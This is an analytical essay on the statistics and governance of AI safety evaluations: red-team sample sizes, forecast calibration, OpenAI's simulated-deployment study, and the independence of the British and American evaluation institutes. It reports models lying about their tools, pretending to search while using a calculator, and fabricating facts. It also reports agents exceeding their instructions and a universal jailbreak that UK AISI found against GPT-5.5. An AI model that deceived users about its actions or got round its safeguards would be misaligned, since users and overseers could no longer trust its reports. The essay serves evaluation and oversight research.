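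Suppose the company behind Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, tests it 300 times for a harmful behaviour and sees no failures. If Heron's true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean trials would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. By the usual 95% standard, the test rules out failure rates above about 1%, but nothing lower. A 1% rate would mean 10,000 failures in a million uses, so the company can't conclude that failures will be rare, even though it can truthfully say that it saw none.

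After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. To show that Heron fails less than once in a million uses, the company would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation is valid only if the company reports all its results. Suppose the true failure rate is 1% and the company runs 20 separate batches of 300 trials, then publishes only one batch, which had no failures. A single batch has a 4.9% chance of having no failures, but the chance that at least one of the 20 has none is about 63%. A reader who saw only the published batch would think she had fairly strong evidence of a failure rate below 1%. The full record would contain about 60 failures in 6,000 trials.

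### What a clean test can establish

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) sets three conditions for drawing conclusions from red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. The test needs enough trials to detect the failure rate that matters. Its prompts must resemble the requests the model will receive in use. The model must also behave well when those prompts are reworded, because it may have learned to refuse a familiar sentence but not the request behind it.

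The table gives Kaur's figures for how many independent prompts a test needs, if the model passes all of them.

| What a clean result would support | Failure rate of 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The result is 10 times as likely if the true rate is half this | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
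| The result is 100 times as likely if the true rate is half this | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and Kaur takes 100,000 as a practical limit. Existing benchmarks can therefore provide good evidence about common failures, and Kaur disagrees with critics who call them worthless. But a clean benchmark says almost nothing about a failure that happens once in 100,000 requests, which may be the kind that matters most if the result is a biological weapon. (Nobody has measured the true rates for such failures, so Kaur's conclusion about them is conditional.)

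The trials also have to be independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If each template yields m prompts and the correlation between their results is ρ, a common approximation of the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 300 prompts provide about as much information as 158 independent ones. The upper limit on Heron's failure rate then rises from 1% to roughly 1.9%, or 19,000 failures in a million uses.

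Kaur also compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts were about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is a good reason not to treat a benchmark score as a failure rate for ordinary use. The comparison doesn't show that the prompts are unlike real attacks, because no large public collection of real attacks exists to compare them with.

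Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a team provokes 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptable ones. Its failure to provoke Heron would be nine times as likely if Heron were acceptable as if it were unsafe. If the team instead provoked 85% of acceptable models, the same failure would be only 1.5 times as likely. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know how the team performs against models known to be unsafe or acceptable. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous capability for comparison but almost never publish the testers' success rate against them. Developers could give these models to outside evaluators too.

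Published reports often omit basic counts. For Claude 2, Anthropic tried 328 prompts five times each and reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. It didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so readers can't work out how often a user would receive one. In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one harm rate published with exact counts for both the numerator and the denominator.

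Kaur proposes four reforms. Evaluators should register their plans in advance and state the strongest claim their results support, with the counts and uncertainty. Independent bodies should hold secret test questions, and independent evaluators should judge whether a test's design is good enough for the claim. A developer could adopt the first two almost immediately. The other two require institutions that mostly don't exist yet, but they would make it much harder for a developer to get a good result by designing an easy test, even if it reports that result accurately.

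### Calibration needs an outcome

Suppose an evaluator makes 20 forecasts about new models, such as "outsiders will get past this safeguard within 90 days", and gives each an 80% chance. Sixteen come true, which is 80%, so she is calibrated. If all 20 had come true, she would have been underconfident.

The Brier score measures the average squared gap between a stated probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it didn't. For the 16 forecasts that came true, the gap is 0.2 and its square is 0.04. For the other four, the gap is 0.8 and its square is 0.64. The score is therefore

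(16 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 20 = 3.2 / 20 = 0.16

Lower scores are better. She would have scored 0.20 by claiming certainty every time and 0.25 by saying 50% every time. Someone who knew which four predictions would fail could have scored 0, so an evaluator can be perfectly calibrated and still not know which predictions will fail. Twenty forecasts are also too few to judge her calibration with much confidence, since a forecaster whose predictions come true only 65% of the time in the long run would get 16 or more right about 12% of the time.

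A capability score can't be calibrated in this way. If Heron solves 60% of a set of hacking puzzles, that score describes a test result and isn't a prediction that can be checked against later events. Calibration requires a forecast, such as how many messages in 100,000 will contain a certain behaviour. An evaluator who judges that Heron falls below a danger threshold could also make a forecast, such as a 90% chance that a second team with three more months and a better harness will agree. Repeated forecasts of this kind would show how much to trust such judgements.

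Developers have often avoided claims that anyone could check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety policies of twelve companies. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and the policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. The scores cover only the written policies, and some companies may have had more precise rules internally. But if a company doesn't publish what it means by "acceptable", outsiders can't later show that it was wrong to call a risk acceptable.

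### OpenAI's simulated deployment

OpenAI has published some forecasts that it could check against later results. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), posted on 16 June, describes how the company estimates the rate of unwanted behaviour before a launch. Staff take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying details and cut each conversation off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model grades the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and the share that fail is the forecast. After the launch, staff grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

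*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) gives the full results for 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4. The table shows failures per 100,000 replies for six of them.

| Behaviour | Previous model, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
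| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Some of these forecasts are impressive. The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as its predecessor. The worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. It was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real service. OpenAI reports that forecasts across several models were typically off by a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 would produce a forecast of about 7 or 15.

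Williams and colleagues' main registered hypothesis was that their simulation's forecasts would beat the assumption that a new model behaves like the last one, but the results did not support it. By the registered scoring rule, the simulation did better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The researchers point out that it did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. This is encouraging, but nobody knows before a launch which rates will change that much, so a reader can't use it to decide which forecasts to trust.

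OpenAI's post emphasises the behaviours that changed most and doesn't mention that the main hypothesis failed. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* then simplified the claim, listing among its key points that the simulation correctly predicted error trends 92% of the time. That figure covers only the 13 cases in which the rate of prohibited content changed by at least half, of which the simulation got 12 right. Over all 27 cases, the simulation predicted the right direction in 20 (74%) and OpenAI's existing tests did so in 16, a smaller advantage than the 92% figure suggests.

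Readers can find this out because the researchers registered their plan publicly and published the whole history. They filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before, by their account, anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. Later they found two errors. One was a mistyped rate for fabricated facts, 74 instead of 267.7, which had made the simulation look better than it was. They corrected it and reported the results before and after. This is much better than usual practice, but the post calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts "pre-registered" without the important detail that they were revised after the model's release.

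OpenAI's own team did all the checking. It made the forecasts, held the private conversation data and ran the graders, and readers have to trust its account of when it first saw the outcomes. Using the same grader before and after release can also hide the grader's errors. If it misses half of all lies in both samples, the forecast will match the observed rate almost perfectly, but both will be half the true rate. An outside evaluator could draw the post-release sample and have people check some of the grades.

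Outsiders can also make their own forecasts, but less accurately. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the method with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. On average, the estimates were within about a factor of three of the real rates, but they were much worse for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks. Sheahan and Carroll could check the estimates against private data because they work for OpenAI. Other researchers could make the same forecasts but would have to ask OpenAI whether they were accurate.

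OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages, and it recommends adversarial testing for those. The results exclude business customers and conversations with attached files, where a model may behave differently.

### Runs that nobody reports

Most evaluations have no public plan to compare with the result. Evaluation Cards, the system that Reuel and colleagues built to gather published scores, covered 635 benchmarks, and none had a link to a registered plan. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings may explain many of these gaps.

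The project's draft checklist covers unreported results. Evaluators should disclose whether they tested earlier versions of the model without reporting the results, when they ran their tests, and who saw the results at each stage. They should also explain what legal or strategic limits restricted publication and how they dealt with the "file-drawer" risk that unwelcome results go unpublished. If a plan has to remain private, its writers can publish a hash of it and later prove that they didn't change it.

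These are the right questions, but answering them is voluntary. Evaluation Cards works from published material, so it can't reveal a test that nobody mentioned. Reuel and colleagues leave it to separate registration systems to record commitments made before a test. Even a registry can miss a trial run done privately before registration. But for a closed model, every run passes through the developer's computers and could leave a record there. An auditor could compare those records with the registry and ask about any discrepancies.

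### A publication procedure

These ideas could be combined into one procedure for a test of Heron:

1. Before the first run, the evaluator files a dated plan with an outside registry. It names the version of Heron, the tests, the number of trials, the scoring rules and the claim that the results could support or refute. She may amend the plan, but the old version stays on record.
2. The plan fixes the date of the report, for example Heron's release date or 60 days after testing ends, whichever comes first. The date still applies if the company cancels the release, because its staff may go on using the model. If the evaluator hasn't finished, she publishes what she has.
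3. The company may request redactions only on grounds listed in advance, such as instructions that would help an attacker, an unfixed security hole, trade secrets or personal data. Apollo's terms with OpenAI already protect findings that are merely unfavourable. An arbitrator who works for neither side settles disputes before the publication date.
4. The report marks each removal, gives the ground for it and says whether it affects the reader's ability to check the conclusion. It also accounts for every registered run, including any that the evaluator abandoned. A body with the power to act on the findings receives the full version.
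5. Once a year, the evaluator scores her past estimates, using the Brier score for events and the ratio of forecast to outcome for rates. Somebody else decides what the outcomes were. She publishes the scores even if they are bad, as Britain's budget forecasters must.

A registered plan need not prevent evaluators from following up surprises, which are often the most important findings. They can investigate whatever they like, provided they report which results came from the plan and which from later exploration. A surprising result should be tested again on fresh data before anyone relies on it.

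The yearly scores could also encourage evaluators to forecast only near-certainties, which would earn them excellent Brier scores but tell the public very little. The registry could prevent this by setting some of the questions itself.

### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Dangerous transcripts and working attacks shouldn't be public, but even a summary can do harm. If a report says that Heron gives good advice on one step of making a weapon and bad advice on the next, a criminal learns which step he needs other help with.

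Redactions can also reveal what they are meant to hide. If evaluators remove biology results only when those results are alarming, readers can infer from a missing page that the model is dangerous. It would be better to publish the same short statement on biology for every model and put the details in a restricted annex, whatever the results. The drawback is that the public would also lose some reassuring details.

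The larger problem with secrecy is that a company can describe an embarrassing finding as dangerous, and outsiders who can't read the finding can't tell the difference. Someone independent of the company therefore has to read the annex and be able to reject a false claim of danger. Secrecy should also have an end date where possible. Details of a security hole could be published once the company fixes it, or after a fixed period if it doesn't. Instructions for making a pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely.

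Most readers need only the verdict, the number of trials, the uncertainty and a description of what the evaluator couldn't test, not the dangerous details. Reporting that Heron crossed a danger threshold gives an attacker some information, but if the model is on sale, he can probably discover this by trying it. The public has no comparable way to find out. It seems right for evaluators to keep the method secret and publish the verdict by default, except where the verdict itself would point to an unfixed weakness.

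Secret forecasts can be scored too. The people who can read the annex could compare its forecasts with what happened and publish only the average Brier score. With enough forecasts, the average would reveal very little about any particular weapon or weakness, but it would show whether the evaluator's confidential warnings were reliable.

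## Whether a government evaluator can be independent of its government

A government evaluator seems well suited to read a confidential annex on weapons, because its staff can hold security clearances and no developer pays them. But they answer to ministers or a president, who, like a developer, may dislike a finding. The government may have promised voters that AI will bring growth, or it may use the model being evaluated in its own intelligence work.

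### The legal position of the British and American institutes

The executive branch, not the legislature, created each of the two best-known government evaluators. British ministers set up UK AISI in November 2023, and the US Commerce Department set up its own institute around the same time. The American institute became CAISI in 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that it has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

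| | UK AISI | CAISSI, formerly CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce |
| Legal basis | Ministerial decision | Departmental decision |
| Annual budget | About £66 million | $10 million |
| How it gets unreleased models | Developers share them voluntarily | Developers share them voluntarily |
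| Publication | Publishes some results, with no statutory duty to do so | Had stopped publishing model assessments by August 2026; still issues guidance |
| Power to delay a release | None | None |

The budget figures come from Mint's *AI oversight*. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that UK AISI relies on developers' goodwill and that only legislation could change this.

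Ministers have treated UK AISI well so far. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports a further £120 million for it in the October 2026 budget. The institute has also been open about its own mistakes. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the institute itself had reported some of the summer's incidents of AI agents exceeding their instructions. But the government could withdraw the extra funding in a later budget.

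The institute is also close to the people it advises. In September the government made Jade Leung both the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to its AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Her dual role should help the institute's findings reach people who can act on them, but it could also make the institute reluctant to publish evidence against a policy she had recommended.

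In late November the institute published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), in which its two directors briefed him on the growing risks of AI. Burnham had asked them to publish it, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He deserves credit for that, but no statute entitles the institute to publish such a letter if a prime minister objects.

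### The dispute over GPT-5.5

In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public. UK AISI had found it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks. It could also complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. OpenAI relied on safeguards to make the model refuse dangerous requests from ordinary customers. UK AISI's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past those safeguards.

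OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that outside testers it had engaged confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity hacking jailbreak. But UK AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration. Shakeel Hashim concluded in Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release, and that no developer should decide this alone.

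Hashim acknowledges that the repairs may have worked and that OpenAI had other defences, such as monitoring requests and banning accounts, so the episode doesn't show that GPT-5.5 was unsafe. Even so, UK AISI, a government evaluator, could do little after finding the jailbreak. It could tell OpenAI, but it couldn't insist on testing the repairs, and OpenAI had no duty to wait.

The law has hardly changed since. In August the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). A month later it still hadn't published the framework (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*), so outsiders couldn't check what developers were being asked to do. In Britain, the AI bill that the previous government promised has not appeared (Mondaq, *AI Judgment Day On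 The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*).

Meanwhile, UK AISI's access to new models became less certain. Anthropic didn't give it Claude Mythos 5.1, saying the model was available only to a set of American organisations. Then the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

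*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a US official who defended the request by saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet only weeks earlier, UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Both accounts can be true only if American agencies had finished with Astra first, which is possible.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the institute regained access after 17 days. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that by 12 October the institute was evaluating the latest models, after work with developers and the US government. The companies had launched the models covered by the request on 22 September, so the institute missed its chance to influence their release. It had lacked power over a developer in April, and in September it lacked power over the developer's government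 as well.

Governments have stronger tools than their evaluators. Business Standard reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. CAISI had no authority to do this. The officials who can stop a release therefore work outside the body that tests the model, and they can act for reasons unrelated to the test findings.

### When governments dislike the figures

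Official statisticians have long worked under governments with a stake in their results. On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added only 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Such revisions are routine, because many employers answer the survey late. President Trump claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged and dismissed the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

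The Senate had confirmed McEntarfer by 86 votes to 8, and she was about a year and a half into a four-year term. The term gave her little protection because the law lets a president remove a commissioner early. Trump first nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation, to replace her, but withdrew the nomination after some Republican senators expressed doubts.

The bureau kept publishing bad news. Five weeks after the dismissal, under an acting commissioner, it reported only 22,000 new jobs in August and revised June's figure to a net loss of jobs. Its career staff calculate the figures by a published method, and the commissioner doesn't choose the result. The dismissal may still have done less visible harm, by making good people less willing to take the job or the public less willing to trust accurate figures.

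Statisticians in other countries have faced worse pressure. Argentina's government removed the official in charge of the consumer price index in 2007, and for years afterwards the official inflation rate was less than half of many private estimates. The government later fined private economists who published their own estimates. In Greece, the statistical office under Andreas Georgiou reported a larger deficit for 2009 than its predecessors had, and the European Union's statisticians accepted the figure. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and a court gave him a suspended sentence for releasing the figures without his board's approval.

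The Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that in April the Commerce Department hired a director for CAISSI and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute has filled in since. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the AP that the White House had recently asked staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that officials could change or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money, which it badly needs.

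There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but the centre has stopped publishing its assessments of models, so the public would have little chance of detecting an alteration. People would notice a missing jobs report within minutes because its release date is public. Assessments of AI models have no scheduled release date, so a government could withhold one unnoticed, without dismissing the official in charge.

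The centre still does some public work. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that in October it helped to issue ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing. It also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 models and found that they usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous. This work is useful, but Scale published the DualChem results, and Meta, an AI developer, bought a 49% stake in Scale in 2025.

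### Protections that other agencies use

A fixed term protects an official only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal. Canada's chief statistician serves for up to five years, and the government can remove him only for cause. He can also insist that a minister put certain instructions in writing and make them public before he acts on them. An AI agency could easily copy this rule, and few ministers would want to sign a public order to withhold a safety finding.

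American law makes this protection harder to provide. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down a similar limit on the president's power to remove the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An American AI evaluator might therefore be safer as an office of Congress, like the budget office described earlier, although it would then depend on congressional leaders.

Preset publication dates prevent a government from delaying bad news until after an election. American statistical agencies announce their release dates well in advance. Since 2017, Britain's Office for National Statistics has also refused to show ministers its figures before publication, so they can't object privately. AI models aren't released on a monthly schedule, but the law could still fix a date for each report in advance, as in the procedure described earlier.

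A government can also punish an evaluator more slowly, by cutting its funding. A protected budget prevents this. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, so Congress can't threaten its funding each year. An AI evaluator could receive the proceeds of a compulsory levy on developers, or several years' funding in advance. The sums needn't be large. Under the voluntary fund that Koivula and Tlaie proposed, a single leading developer would contribute at least as much as CAISSI's entire annual budget.

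A statutory right of access would have been the most useful protection in the GPT-5.5 dispute. British law already lets the Office for National Statistics require businesses to supply information for official statistics. A similar power for UK AISI would have to cover the final safeguards as well as the model, and give the institute time to retest those safeguards after the developer repairs them. Otherwise a developer could comply and still launch a version that no independent evaluator had checked.

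The evaluator also needs a narrow job. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers to the government and to private customers. The government thinks the country's AI assurance industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. Supporting the industry may be good economic policy, but an institute responsible for its growth would find it awkward to report that its tests don't work.

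### Who runs the models in joint tests

Most countries have no institute comparable to the British one, so they rely partly on other states' work. Adan and colleagues examined what the weaker partners control in such arrangements. Their framework, called PAAI, asks four questions:

- Power: who decides what evaluators test and how, and who controls the computers, data, funding and models?
- Access: on what terms can the evaluator use these resources, and for how long?
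- Adequacy: is the test rigorous, and does it suit the places where people will use the model?
- Independence: can the evaluator choose, run, publish and continue its work without somebody else's approval?

They applied it to three exercises by an international network of AI safety institutes: a pilot in November 2024, tests of languages and hacking in February 2025, and tests of AI agents that July. They coded what each of the ten institutes did from published reports. In the table, "1 of 2" means the reports record some role for the institute in two exercises, and this particular role in one.

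| Institute | Led the exercise | Ran models | Led or designed new parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and the United Kingdom (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Japan and the United States (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| France | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| South Korea | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| EU AI Office | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Kenya | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
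| Canada | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Others often supplied translations, annotations or tasks, though four of the six institutes that never led ran models at least once. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise. Singapore's institute ran them on its own platform and scored them by its own rules, and the records don't show that Kenya had a right to run them again.

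Adan and colleagues caution that a role missing from a report may still have existed, and that Canada or Kenya may have preferred the work they did. Their definition of independence also includes the ability to run tests, which partly explains why evaluators without computers score badly.

Their evidence on scoring is also mixed. In July, automated scorers disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases and were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which might suggest that leaders neglect other people's languages. In the February exercise, though, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, and Japan was one of the leaders, so having authority over a test evidently doesn't guarantee that it works in one's own language.

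### Relying on another country's evaluator

Suppose Kenya wants to know whether a new American model can write convincing phishing messages in Kiswahili, and asks UK AISI to find out before the model's release. The developer has to give the institute access, and the White House must not object. British staff have to put the request ahead of their own government's priorities, and their scorer has to work in Kiswahili. If any of these conditions is not met, Kenya gets no answer or a poor one.

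Burnham's November offer to share UK AISI's expertise with other countries would help with some of this. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also argue that Britain can act as an honest broker because the institute doesn't belong to either AI superpower. The 17 days without access suggest a limit to this role, since the institute needed Washington's permission. A British law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but an American company might respond by launching there later.

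A country can reduce its dependence without building its own version of UK AISI. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint test lead at least one part of it, receive models and computing power directly under written, multi-year terms, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. Some of this would take little computing power. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, used only about 20 hours of processor time for a speech recognition study that it controlled from start to finish. At least the first two joint exercises used models with downloadable weights, so participants could have repeated those tests without asking a developer, but they would still need someone's permission to test an unreleased closed model.

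### Compulsion and classified tests

The argument for state evaluators is that only governments can force a developer to give evaluators access and only they can handle classified tests. The first point is true of governments but not yet of their evaluators, since neither UK AISI nor CAISI can compel a developer to do anything. Compulsion requires a law, but a legislature could grant the power to licensed auditors or to a body that ministers don't control, as Britain did for its statisticians.

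Access to secrets is a stronger argument for state evaluators. UK AISI says state evaluators can use national security information that others lack, and that detailed modelling of a risk often requires sensitive knowledge of who might cause harm and how. A private tester who doesn't know which step in making a weapon stops real terrorists may test the wrong one. Governments give security clearances to contractors, so outsiders could do some of this work, but a government that dislikes a contractor's report can withdraw the clearance.

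Independence from government is therefore hardest to achieve in classified tests, but these are only part of the work. Tests of whether a model deceives its users or deletes their files rarely need state secrets, and a government has no special claim to run them. UK AISI wrote in its early years that the science was too immature for evaluators to certify a system as safe, which is a reason to be careful about giving any evaluator, public or private, a veto over releases.

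A legislature can supply some of the missing independence for the secret part of an assessment. A cross-party committee with security clearances and a right to the full assessment could check whether the government's public summary was fair. The evaluator would need to send the assessment directly to the committee and to ministers at the same time, so that nobody could revise it first.
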